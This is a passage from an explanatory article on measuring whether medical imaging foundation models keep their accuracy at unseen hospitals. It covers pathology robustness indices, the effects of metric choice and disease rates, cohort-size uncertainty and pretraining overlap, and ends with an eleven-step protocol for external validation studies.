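| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% |

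CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumour equally well on these patches, yet their margins are at opposite ends of the scale. Among the 20 pathology models, the margin's rank correlation was 0.56 with tumour accuracy and −0.94 with hospital accuracy. A simple test of how well the features identify the hospital therefore ranks the models in nearly the same order, reversed, as Grisi and colleagues note. In their view, the margin's advantage is that it can be calculated for each patch. Even the best models had some patches with strongly negative margins, which an average can hide.

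A good margin does not make a model useful. DINOv2-B has a better margin than UNI, but it misclassifies 8% of the Camelyon patches, compared with 2% for UNI. DINOv2-B's features carry less information than UNI's about both the hospital and the tumour.

The amount of pretraining data does not reliably predict a good margin either. Hibou-L, pretrained on over a million slides, has the worst median margin on Camelyon. Midnight-12k, pretrained on 12,000, ranked first on PathoROB's other two datasets, TCGA and Tolkach-ESCA. Part of its lead on TCGA may come from overlap, because all 12,000 slides came from TCGA. In a separate comparison within the oesophageal data, its advantage grew most on patches from TCGA, but it still led after Grisi and colleagues removed those patches.

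### Making the hospital predict the label

Hospital information in the features may be harmless if a classifier can ignore it. Grisi and colleagues tested this with a protocol from PathoROB that resembles Zech and colleagues' experiment with pneumonia rates. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features and changed the mix of training patches in steps. At one extreme, every hospital contributed the same proportion of each tissue class. At the other, in the Camelyon data, one hospital contributed all the tumour patches and another all the healthy ones. They kept the size of the training set and the overall shares of each class and hospital constant.

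They tested each classifier on balanced patches from the known hospitals and on patches from hospitals absent from its training set. They measured the damage as the accuracy lost divided by the above-chance accuracy the classifier had with balanced training data, averaged over all the steps. PathoROB had divided by total accuracy, so on a two-class task, falls from 95% to 79.2% and from 60% to 50% both counted as a 16.7% loss. Under the new measure, they count as losses of 35% and 100%.

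Models with higher margins were more resistant to the shortcut. On Tolkach-ESCA, the rank correlation between margin and resistance was 0.93 at known hospitals and 0.77 at unseen ones. The correlations for PathoROB's index were similar, at 0.92 and 0.84. With only 20 models, the 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. That interval assumes that the models are independent, but some are not. H0-mini, for instance, was trained to imitate H-optimus-0. The margin on this dataset also used patches from at least one source that the classifiers had not seen.

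Higher ID accuracy could explain part of these correlations, since models with better features might have both higher margins and smaller losses. The published numbers allow a check. Let *a* be the correlation between margin and resistance, *b* the correlation between margin and tissue accuracy, and *x* the correlation between tissue accuracy and resistance, which Grisi and colleagues do not give. The partial correlation between margin and resistance, with tissue accuracy held fixed, is

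$$r = \frac{a - bx}{\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-x^2)}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - b^2}{1 - b^2}}$$

The bound follows because the fraction is smallest when *x* equals *b*/*a*. It applies whenever *a* is positive and larger than *b*. The table gives *a*, *b* and the resulting lowest possible value of *r*. The values of *b* for TCGA and Tolkach-ESCA were calculated from the published scores of the 20 models.

| Dataset | *b* | *a*, known hospitals | Lowest possible *r* | *a*, unseen hospitals | Lowest possible *r* |
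|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| TCGA | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

At known hospitals, the margin is clearly related to resistance beyond what tissue accuracy explains, but the relation could be much weaker at unseen hospitals. The bounds are approximate because this check measures tissue accuracy with nearest-neighbour classifiers, whereas the experiment uses linear ones.

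Resistance to a shortcut also differs from effective robustness. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data is 95% accurate at known hospitals and 75% accurate at an unseen one, and both figures stay the same as the hospital becomes a better predictor of the label in the training data. By this measure it would lose no accuracy at either, although it makes five times as many errors at the unseen hospital. The experiment shows which models tolerate a badly mixed training set, but not which ones do better at a new hospital than their ID accuracy would predict.

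### When a weak signature goes with poor transfer

Ebbert and Della Corte studied the signatures of individual slides, rather than hospitals, in seven models. They used nine prostate biopsies from one Dutch hospital and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers to grade the cancer in each patch. With Virchow2, 55% of a patch's nearest neighbours came from the same slide, the lowest share of the seven models, compared with 11% expected by chance. But when they trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, Virchow2's accuracy was 47.2%, tied for the lowest. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had the most recognisable slides and the highest accuracy on new ones, 59.7%.

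HistoEncoder was also the most accurate model when the training and test patches came from the same slide, at 79.6%, so its lead on new slides may largely reflect better features for prostate tissue. Nine slides and seven models are too few to fit a line. The results show that a model with a weak signature of the source still needs features that describe the disease well.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) measured classifier performance directly in controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN held up well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that one slide from the new hospital closed about half of the accuracy gap in ordinary networks.

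### Fine-tuning the signature away

If the hospital's signature harms a model, removing it should help. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten foundation models without labels to make their features less sensitive to scanners and stains. All four researchers work at the company Waiv, which released two of the resulting models. The PathoROB index improved for every model, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

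They also tested the models on three collections of other tasks, including classifying tissue patches, predicting gene activity and predicting patient outcomes from whole slides. Every model improved its overall rank. They report an average performance gain of 43%, but that figure is a change in ranks, and the underlying scores changed much less. The average score on whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity from 0.398 to 0.411.

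Although robustness and performance rose together, the higher index is probably not a by-product of better features, because the index can change a great deal while ID accuracy hardly changes. In patch classification, linear classifiers averaged 83.2% over the ten models on the original features and 83.3% on the fine-tuned features. UNI2-h fell from 86.3% to 85.5% while its index rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

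The new features also seem to work for hospitals that were not used in the fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues grouped the Camelyon patches by their Phikon-v2 features and scored how well the groups matched the true labels, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. With fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with the presence of tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

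A further test used tissue samples that had each been digitised on five scanners, so only the scanner varied. The features of a patch from one scanner were used to find the same patch from the other scanners among many similar ones. H-optimus-0's retrieval score rose from 0.91 to 0.99 after fine-tuning. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* that a small trained add-on left fewer signs of the source dataset in a model's features.

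Neither result shows how much accuracy a diagnostic classifier keeps at a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure this.

### Larger models and altered images

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models and two older convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on four patch datasets. They trained one linear layer on each model's frozen features, then altered the test images in eleven ways, including noise, blur and stain changes. Robustness improved modestly with model size up to about 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion showed no further gain.

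Their robustness score is the average AUROC over increasing strengths of alteration, so it mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. A model whose AUROC falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.75 gets the same score, 0.85, as one that stays at 0.85 throughout. This may help explain why Phikon-v2 ranked among the best models here, although its Robustness Index is among the lowest. The two tests also measure different things, since a model can perform well on blurred or noisy images and still group its patches by hospital.

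Yajnik and colleagues also created artificial shifts by grouping each dataset's patches by their features and holding out whole groups for testing, so that the test patches differed from the training patches. On average, AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. The better foundation models lost about 0.07, while some older models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36. Model size was only weakly correlated with AUROC under these shifts, at 0.22. But the held-out groups may not correspond to hospitals, and Yajnik and colleagues did not check whether the models that lost less were simply those with a higher AUROC to begin with.

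### How to separate robustness from accuracy

The missing analysis would combine both approaches. A team would take features from many foundation models and train the same kind of classifier on each, using patients from a few hospitals and a balanced mix of labels. It would score every classifier on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from unseen ones. Networks trained from scratch on the same patients would supply the baseline line and thus the effective robustness of each foundation model. The team could then check whether the Robustness Index *R* improves the prediction:

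$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) + b + cR$$

If *c* is close to zero, the index adds almost nothing to the prediction from ID accuracy. If *c* is clearly positive, models with a weaker hospital signature do better at new hospitals than their ID accuracy predicts. For example, with *a* = 0.9, *b* = −0.2 and *c* = 0.5, two models with 90% ID accuracy and indices of 0 and 0.2 have expected accuracies of 83.0% and 85.4% at the new hospital.

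De Jong, Grisi, Filiot, Yajnik and their colleagues did not run this analysis, although some of them have most of the data. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on balanced data for 20 models and tested them at known and unseen hospitals, so they could plot one accuracy against the other without training anything new. Yajnik and colleagues could make a similar plot from the ordinary and shifted AUROCs of their 14 networks. These plots would show whether the index or the margin explains the scatter among pretrained models, but not whether those models lie above a from-scratch baseline.

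The fine-tuned models allow the most direct test. Ten pairs of an original model and its fine-tuned version already exist, and the two models in each pair have the same architecture and nearly the same ID accuracy on patches but very different indices. If classifiers built on both were tested at a hospital absent from their training data, almost any difference in accuracy between them would be a difference in effective robustness.

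Even a positive result would not show how much of it is due to the models' pretraining data. Shi and colleagues' approach to fair comparison requires an ID test set from every source that a model learned from. Nine of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues compared were pretrained on private slide collections, so outside researchers cannot build these test sets for them.

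## Metrics, comparison models and cohort sizes that change the answer

The medical studies of internal and external performance used different scores and compared different kinds of models, so their results cannot be compared directly. The table below lists them together with one further task, outlining organs and tumours in 3D scans. For that task, *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks pretrained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes with nnU-Net, which trains a network from scratch for each dataset. The study scored the outlines with Dice, which is twice the volume that the predicted and reference outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes.

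| Task and study | Models | Metric | Did a line hold? | Pretrained models against a from-scratch line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, Miller and colleagues | Many architectures, up to ten seeds each | Accuracy | No, except with random colour changes | No, there was no usable line |
| Tumour patches, Salaudeen and colleagues | 944 | Accuracy | Yes overall, reversed on some patches | No, one pool of models |
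| Chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues | 3,456 | AUROC | High correlation, no slopes given | No, all started from ImageNet weights |
| Chest X-rays, Rafferty and Rajan | 28 | AUROC, AUPRC, F1 | No consistent order | No, they compared architectures |
| Chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues | 1,800 | Accuracy | Yes overall, reversed on 55,000 images | No, one pool of models |
| MRI reconstruction, Darestani and colleagues | About 15 | SSIM | Yes | No pretrained models |
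| MRI reconstruction, Lin and Heckel | Three network types, several versions each | SSIM | Yes, for networks trained on one source | Networks trained on several sources lay above it |
| 3D segmentation, Harsy and colleagues | Two new networks, nnU-Net and earlier foundation models | Dice | They used ranks and paired differences | Direct comparison with nnU-Net |
| Pathology features, de Jong and colleagues | 10 | Robustness Index | They measured features, not external accuracy | Pretrained models only |

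Lin and Heckel came closest to a full test, but they varied the training scans, not the pretraining.

### Accuracy moves with the disease rate

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of sick patients (sensitivity 0.9) and clears 80% of healthy ones (specificity 0.8). If a share π of patients is sick, its accuracy is

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.8\,(1-\pi)$$

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has 85% accuracy at a hospital where half the patients are sick and 81% at one where a tenth are. A second classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity also has 85% accuracy at the first hospital, but 89% at the second. On a plot of external against internal accuracy, the second classifier would be 8 points above the first, although neither classifier's sensitivity or specificity changed between hospitals.

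Disease rates can differ widely between hospitals. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, 39.8% of the Boston X-rays show no abnormality, compared with 10.0% of the Stanford ones. Only 3.4% of the Boston X-rays show a collapsed lung, so a network that never reported one would be 96.6% accurate on that finding.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this effect and is 85% for both classifiers at any disease rate. Accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS needs no such correction because half of the tissue patches in every part of the dataset contain tumour.

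### What AUROC corrects

AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones in pairs, so the number of each does not affect its expected value. It also suits the probit scale. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the sick patients' average is higher by *d′*. The difference between a random sick patient's score and a random healthy patient's then has mean *d′* and variance 2. The chance that this difference is positive is

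$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probit transform turns AUROC into a distance between the two groups' scores. Networks often produce scores bunched near 0 and 1, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula still holds if stretching the scale without changing their order would make both groups' scores normal with equal spread.

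When the decision threshold is halfway between the groups, accuracy is Φ(*d′*/2), and the probit of AUROC is √2 times the probit of accuracy. If the accuracies follow a line with slope *a* and offset *b* on probit axes, the AUROCs follow a line with the same slope and an offset of √2·*b*. The two-hospital toy model meets these conditions, so both metrics would lead to the same verdict there.

AUROC and accuracy can disagree when the threshold no longer fits. A model with *d′* = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84% on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by 1, the AUROC doesn't change but the accuracy falls to 74%. A study that reports only AUROC would miss this loss, and readers who see only accuracy might blame the network's features for a problem that a new threshold would solve.

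AUROC also depends on how ill the sick patients are. If severe cases score on average 3 standard deviations above healthy patients and mild cases score 1 above, the AUROCs are 0.98 and 0.76. A hospital where half the cases are severe would then measure 0.87, and one where a fifth are severe would measure 0.80. The mix of patients without pneumonia matters too, since those with other lung diseases are harder to tell from pneumonia cases than people with clear lungs.

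If the mix of mild and severe cases affects all models about equally, the baseline line accounts for it, because the comparison models are tested on the same patients. But a pretrained network that is especially good at mild cases would lie above the line at a hospital with many of them, and might lose that advantage at a referral centre, where fewer cases are mild. Scoring mild and severe cases separately would show whether the gain comes from the mix of patients.

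### Metrics that fall further

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, summarises precision over all thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity at one threshold. AUPRC and F1 both change with the disease rate. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 has a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.86 when half the patients have the disease. When a tenth of them have it, the same classifier has a precision of 33% and an F1 of 0.49.

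Rafferty and Rajan report that AUPRC and F1 fell more, and more often, than AUROC at the external hospitals. Across the 84 external tests they report, AUROC fell by 0.25 on average and AUPRC by 0.37, and AUPRC fell further than AUROC in 72 of the tests. F1 was between 0.68 and 0.85 for networks trained and tested on CheXpert, and between 0.24 and 0.34 when the same networks were tested on MIMIC-CXR.

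AUPRC dropped more than AUROC partly because it has further to fall. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the disease rate, which averages about 0.17 over the six categories in each of these datasets. As a share of the internal score's distance above chance, the average loss was 66% for AUROC and 77% for AUPRC, which are much closer than the raw drops.

Rafferty and Rajan interpret the larger drops as a sign that the shift harms calibration and the retrieval of sick patients more than the ranking. This is convincing for F1, because they kept the thresholds from the training hospital. It is less convincing for AUPRC, which depends only on the ranking but gives more weight to errors among the highest-scoring patients. Miscalibration that raised every score without changing the ranking would leave AUPRC unchanged.

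The Dice score also depends on tumour size. If a network draws every tumour as a sphere with a radius one voxel (3D pixel) too large, its Dice is 0.86 for a tumour with a radius of 10 voxels and 0.59 for one with a radius of 3. The network would therefore score lower at a hospital that finds tumours earlier, when they are smaller, even though it makes the same error.

In MRI reconstruction, Darestani and colleagues checked whether SSIM agrees with the recovery of small details. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, they measured the pixel error within the marked regions only. The four methods ranked the same as on SSIM, with VarNet best and ℓ1-minimisation worst. This supports using SSIM to rank methods, but the sample is small, and the matching ranking does not show that the best method recovers enough detail. Darestani and colleagues also note that every network in the 2019 fastMRI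 challenge missed one small tear of the meniscus, the cartilage in the knee.

### How many patients

A model that is right for 83% of 1,000 patients has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points, which falls to about ±0.7 with 10,000 patients. Model D in the earlier worked example had an effective robustness of 3.0 points, so an external cohort of 1,000 is barely large enough to measure an effect of that size, even if nothing else were uncertain.

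The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, patients with the disease or patients without it. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.02 if 500 of 1,000 patients are sick, and about ±0.05 if only 100 are. These figures assume one independent result per patient. If a study has several images per patient, the sample size is the number of patients, not images, as with the ten slides from the Camelyon17 test hospital. The 18 knee volumes from Stanford in the MRI study provide at most 18 independent cases, however many slices they contain.

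Testing all models on the same patients makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose a pretrained network is right for 86% of 1,000 patients and a comparison network for 83%. If the two networks had read different patients, the margin on the 3-point difference would be about ±3.2. If they read the same patients, those on whom both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the difference. With *b* patients whom only the pretrained network gets right and *c* whom only the other gets right, the standard error is

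$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 70, *c* = 40 and *n* = 1,000, the margin shrinks to about ±2.0, and the difference becomes distinguishable from zero.

Harsy and colleagues compared models with a paired bootstrap, which draws a new set of patients from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates both models' scores on that set, and does this many times. They counted one model as better than another only when the whole 95% interval for the difference was above zero. The same procedure works for AUROC, Dice or any other score.

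### Error in the line itself

Effective robustness has more sources of error than a difference between two models, because the internal score is also an estimate and any error in it changes the expected external accuracy. On the line from the worked example, with slope 0.9 and offset −0.2, a 1-point error in internal accuracy around 90% changes the expected external accuracy by 1.3 points.

The fitted line has its own uncertainty. If *n* comparison models have internal probit scores *xᵢ* with mean *x̄* and scatter around the line with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the line at a score *x₀* is

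$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

The second term is small only if the comparison models' internal scores vary widely or *x₀* is close to their average. Suppose 20 comparison models have a mean internal accuracy of 80% and scatter around the line by about 2 points. If two thirds of them lie between 67% and 89%, the line's margin at 90% internal accuracy is about ±1.4 points. If they are bunched between 79% and 81%, the margin is about ±8 points, and an effective robustness of 3 points can't be distinguished from zero.

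Model D had 90% internal and 86% external accuracy. If each hospital supplied 1,000 test patients and the comparison models were widely spread in accuracy, the margins of error would be ±2.2 percentage points for the external score, ±2.4 for the internal score after the line converts it to a predicted external score, and ±1.4 for the line itself. If these errors are independent, the combined margin is about ±3.5, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000 patients at each hospital, the combined margin is about ±1.7, and most of it comes from the line, so training more comparison models would then help more than finding more patients.

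The errors are correlated, because an unusually difficult group of patients lowers the comparison models' scores too. A bootstrap can account for this if it redraws the patients at both hospitals, rescores every model and refits the line each time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals that Miller and colleagues draw around each point show the sampling error in that model's accuracy, but not the error in the line.

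Individual models can also scatter around a precisely estimated line. With a scatter of 2 points, a new from-scratch model in this example could easily fall 4 points above or below the line. Model D's 3-point deviation would then be unremarkable for a single network, however many patients it was tested on. Averaging over several seeds would reduce the random part of that scatter.

High correlations can also be uncertain. A correlation of 0.85 across 20 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues added models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. With that rule, they could tell when the correlation had settled for the kinds of models they sampled, but a different mix of architectures could still give another value.

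### Which models belong on the line

Comparison models should use the same labels, image preparation and patient split as the pretrained models. If the question is whether pretraining helps at all, they should learn only from the task's own data. A network pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet is a suitable comparison if the question is whether medical pretraining adds anything to ImageNet pretraining, but the paper has to make this clear.

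Weak comparison models can make almost any pretrained model look good. Harsy and colleagues found that none of the earlier foundation models they compared beat nnU-Net across the segmentation datasets, although many had done well in narrower tests. Their own convolutional network beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points on average. A study that used a poorly tuned network trained from scratch as its baseline could have reported a gain for all of these models.

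*From Adults to Children* (2026) shows that the adaptation method can matter as much as the choice of network. It trains chest X-ray foundation models and two ImageNet-pretrained networks on adults and tests them on children. When only a final layer was trained, BiomedCLIP, MedCLIP and RAD-DINO had AUROCs of roughly 0.75 or more on children, compared with 0.56 for DenseNet-121 and 0.47 for EfficientNet-B0. The foundation models' advantage changed when the networks were fine-tuned more extensively. An AUROC of 0.47 is worse than guessing, so the frozen EfficientNet-B0 result is weak evidence of how an ordinary, fully trained network would perform on children.

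The line also needs comparison models that match the pretrained model's internal score. Pretrained networks often score higher internally than any network trained from scratch, so the line has to be extrapolated to reach them. Shi and colleagues widened the range of their baseline by training on subsets of the data, and they excluded downloaded and fine-tuned models from the fit. A medical team could do the same and also fine-tune the pretrained network on fewer labelled cases, lowering its internal score until it overlaps with those of the networks trained from scratch. If the scores never overlap, the team can report that the pretrained network is more accurate, but not how much of its external gain lies above the line.

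Near-copies of one network should not dominate the fit. Two hundred versions of a DenseNet trained with different learning rates give a precise line for DenseNets but little information about how much other architectures would scatter. Refitting with each architecture removed in turn shows whether the conclusion depends on any one of them.

### Pretraining data that contain the external hospital

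If a model's pretraining data include external patients, its external score is partly an internal one. Suppose a fifth of the external X-rays were in the pretraining data with their reports, and the model classifies 98% of those and 83% of the others correctly. Its external accuracy is 86%, so it appears to have an effective robustness of 3 points even though it is no better on new patients. Pretraining on the images alone is less likely to reveal individual diagnoses, but the model can still learn the characteristics of images from the hospital's scanner. A developer may want that benefit, but it does not show how the model would perform at a hospital whose images were not in the pretraining data.

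Overlap between pretraining and validation data is easy to overlook because developers often pretrain on the same public datasets that others use for external validation. The pretraining collection of Harsy and colleagues comes from 125 sources and includes 105,629 volumes from small public datasets, so anyone who tests their networks on a public dataset has to check the list of sources first. Two datasets with different names can also come from the same place. Yang and colleagues list both ChestX-ray14 and SIIM as coming from Bethesda, so SIIM does not provide images from a new hospital for testing a network pretrained on ChestX-ray14.

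### How many studies have external data at all

Few studies of medical foundation models collected the data needed for such an analysis. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, searched five databases on 1 August 2026 and found 705 studies that adapted a foundation model to a medical imaging task. They confirmed independent external validation, with a named outside cohort or source, in 173 of them (24.5%). The share was 18.1% for CT, 23.4% for MRI, 25.5% for tissue slides and 31.3% for endoscopy and surgical video.

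Of the 705 studies, 322 were formally published and compared ways of adapting the same pretrained model, or versions of it with parts removed. In 97 of these (30.1%), at least one compared version had a qualifying external test. This criterion does not require a network trained from scratch, so these 97 studies may still lack the models needed for a baseline line. Phuntsho and colleagues did not rate the strength of evidence as high in any of the 705 studies, and only ten studies reported calibration or uncertainty.

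The true share of studies with external validation could be somewhat different. The reviewers could not obtain the full text of 306 of the 1,096 reports they sought, and they divided the papers among themselves instead of all checking each one. They also counted external validation only when they could confirm it from what the papers reported. But even after correcting for a modest undercount, most studies would still have no second hospital on which to test a model.

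### A protocol for an external validation study

A team with one internal hospital and at least one external one could test for effective robustness as follows.

1. **Write the plan before scoring any external patient.** Choose the main metric, the comparison models and the smallest effective robustness that would matter in practice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, AUROC on probit axes is a reasonable main metric. Report sensitivity and specificity at fixed thresholds as well.

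2. **Trace the pretraining data.** List every source and remove external patients who appear in it. If the developers do not disclose their sources, say that overlap is possible and do not claim robustness to unfamiliar hospitals.

3. **Split by patient.** Keep all images from one person on the same side of the split, and take the internal test from patients whom no model saw during training or tuning. Leave the external patients out of model selection and early stopping.

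4. **Estimate the cohort size.** Simulate the whole analysis with plausible scores to see whether the planned number of patients could detect the chosen effect. Count sick and healthy patients separately. If the margin is too wide, add patients or comparison models, depending on which contributes more error.

5. **Train the comparison models from scratch.** Use several architectures and several seeds, and train on different fractions of the labelled cases. Twenty models are a sensible minimum when the line is tight, and a task as erratic as Camelyon17 needs many more. Include at least one strong baseline that specialists would actually use.

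6. **Train the pretrained models with the same care.** Give them the same labelled cases, tuning effort and number of seeds. Fine-tune some on smaller subsets so that their internal scores overlap with those of the comparison models.

7. **Score every model on the same patients.** Keep external hospitals separate, because pooling them lets differences in disease rates affect AUROC. Record each model's score for each patient, which makes the paired analysis possible.

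8. **Plot the comparison models and look for a line.** Fit it without the pretrained models, then check the scatter, the range of internal scores and the effect of leaving out one architecture. If the points do not follow a line, stop here and report paired differences in external performance instead of effective robustness.

9. **Place the pretrained models on the plot.** Calculate each model's effective robustness, and its relative robustness against the from-scratch version of the same architecture. Bootstrap the patients at both hospitals and refit the line each time, and show the variation between seeds separately. Pretraining has a good claim to have added robustness if both quantities are clearly positive.

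10. **Try to break a positive result.** Repeat the analysis with balanced accuracy, at a second external hospital and in patient groups chosen in advance, such as mild cases or people with chest tubes. If labelled images from a pretraining source are available, add a second internal test, as Shi and colleagues do, and see whether the gain survives.

11. **Publish the scores of all models.** Include the failed runs and the internal and external score of each model, with per-patient predictions where privacy rules allow. Another team can then add a new network to the same plot without training the comparison models again.
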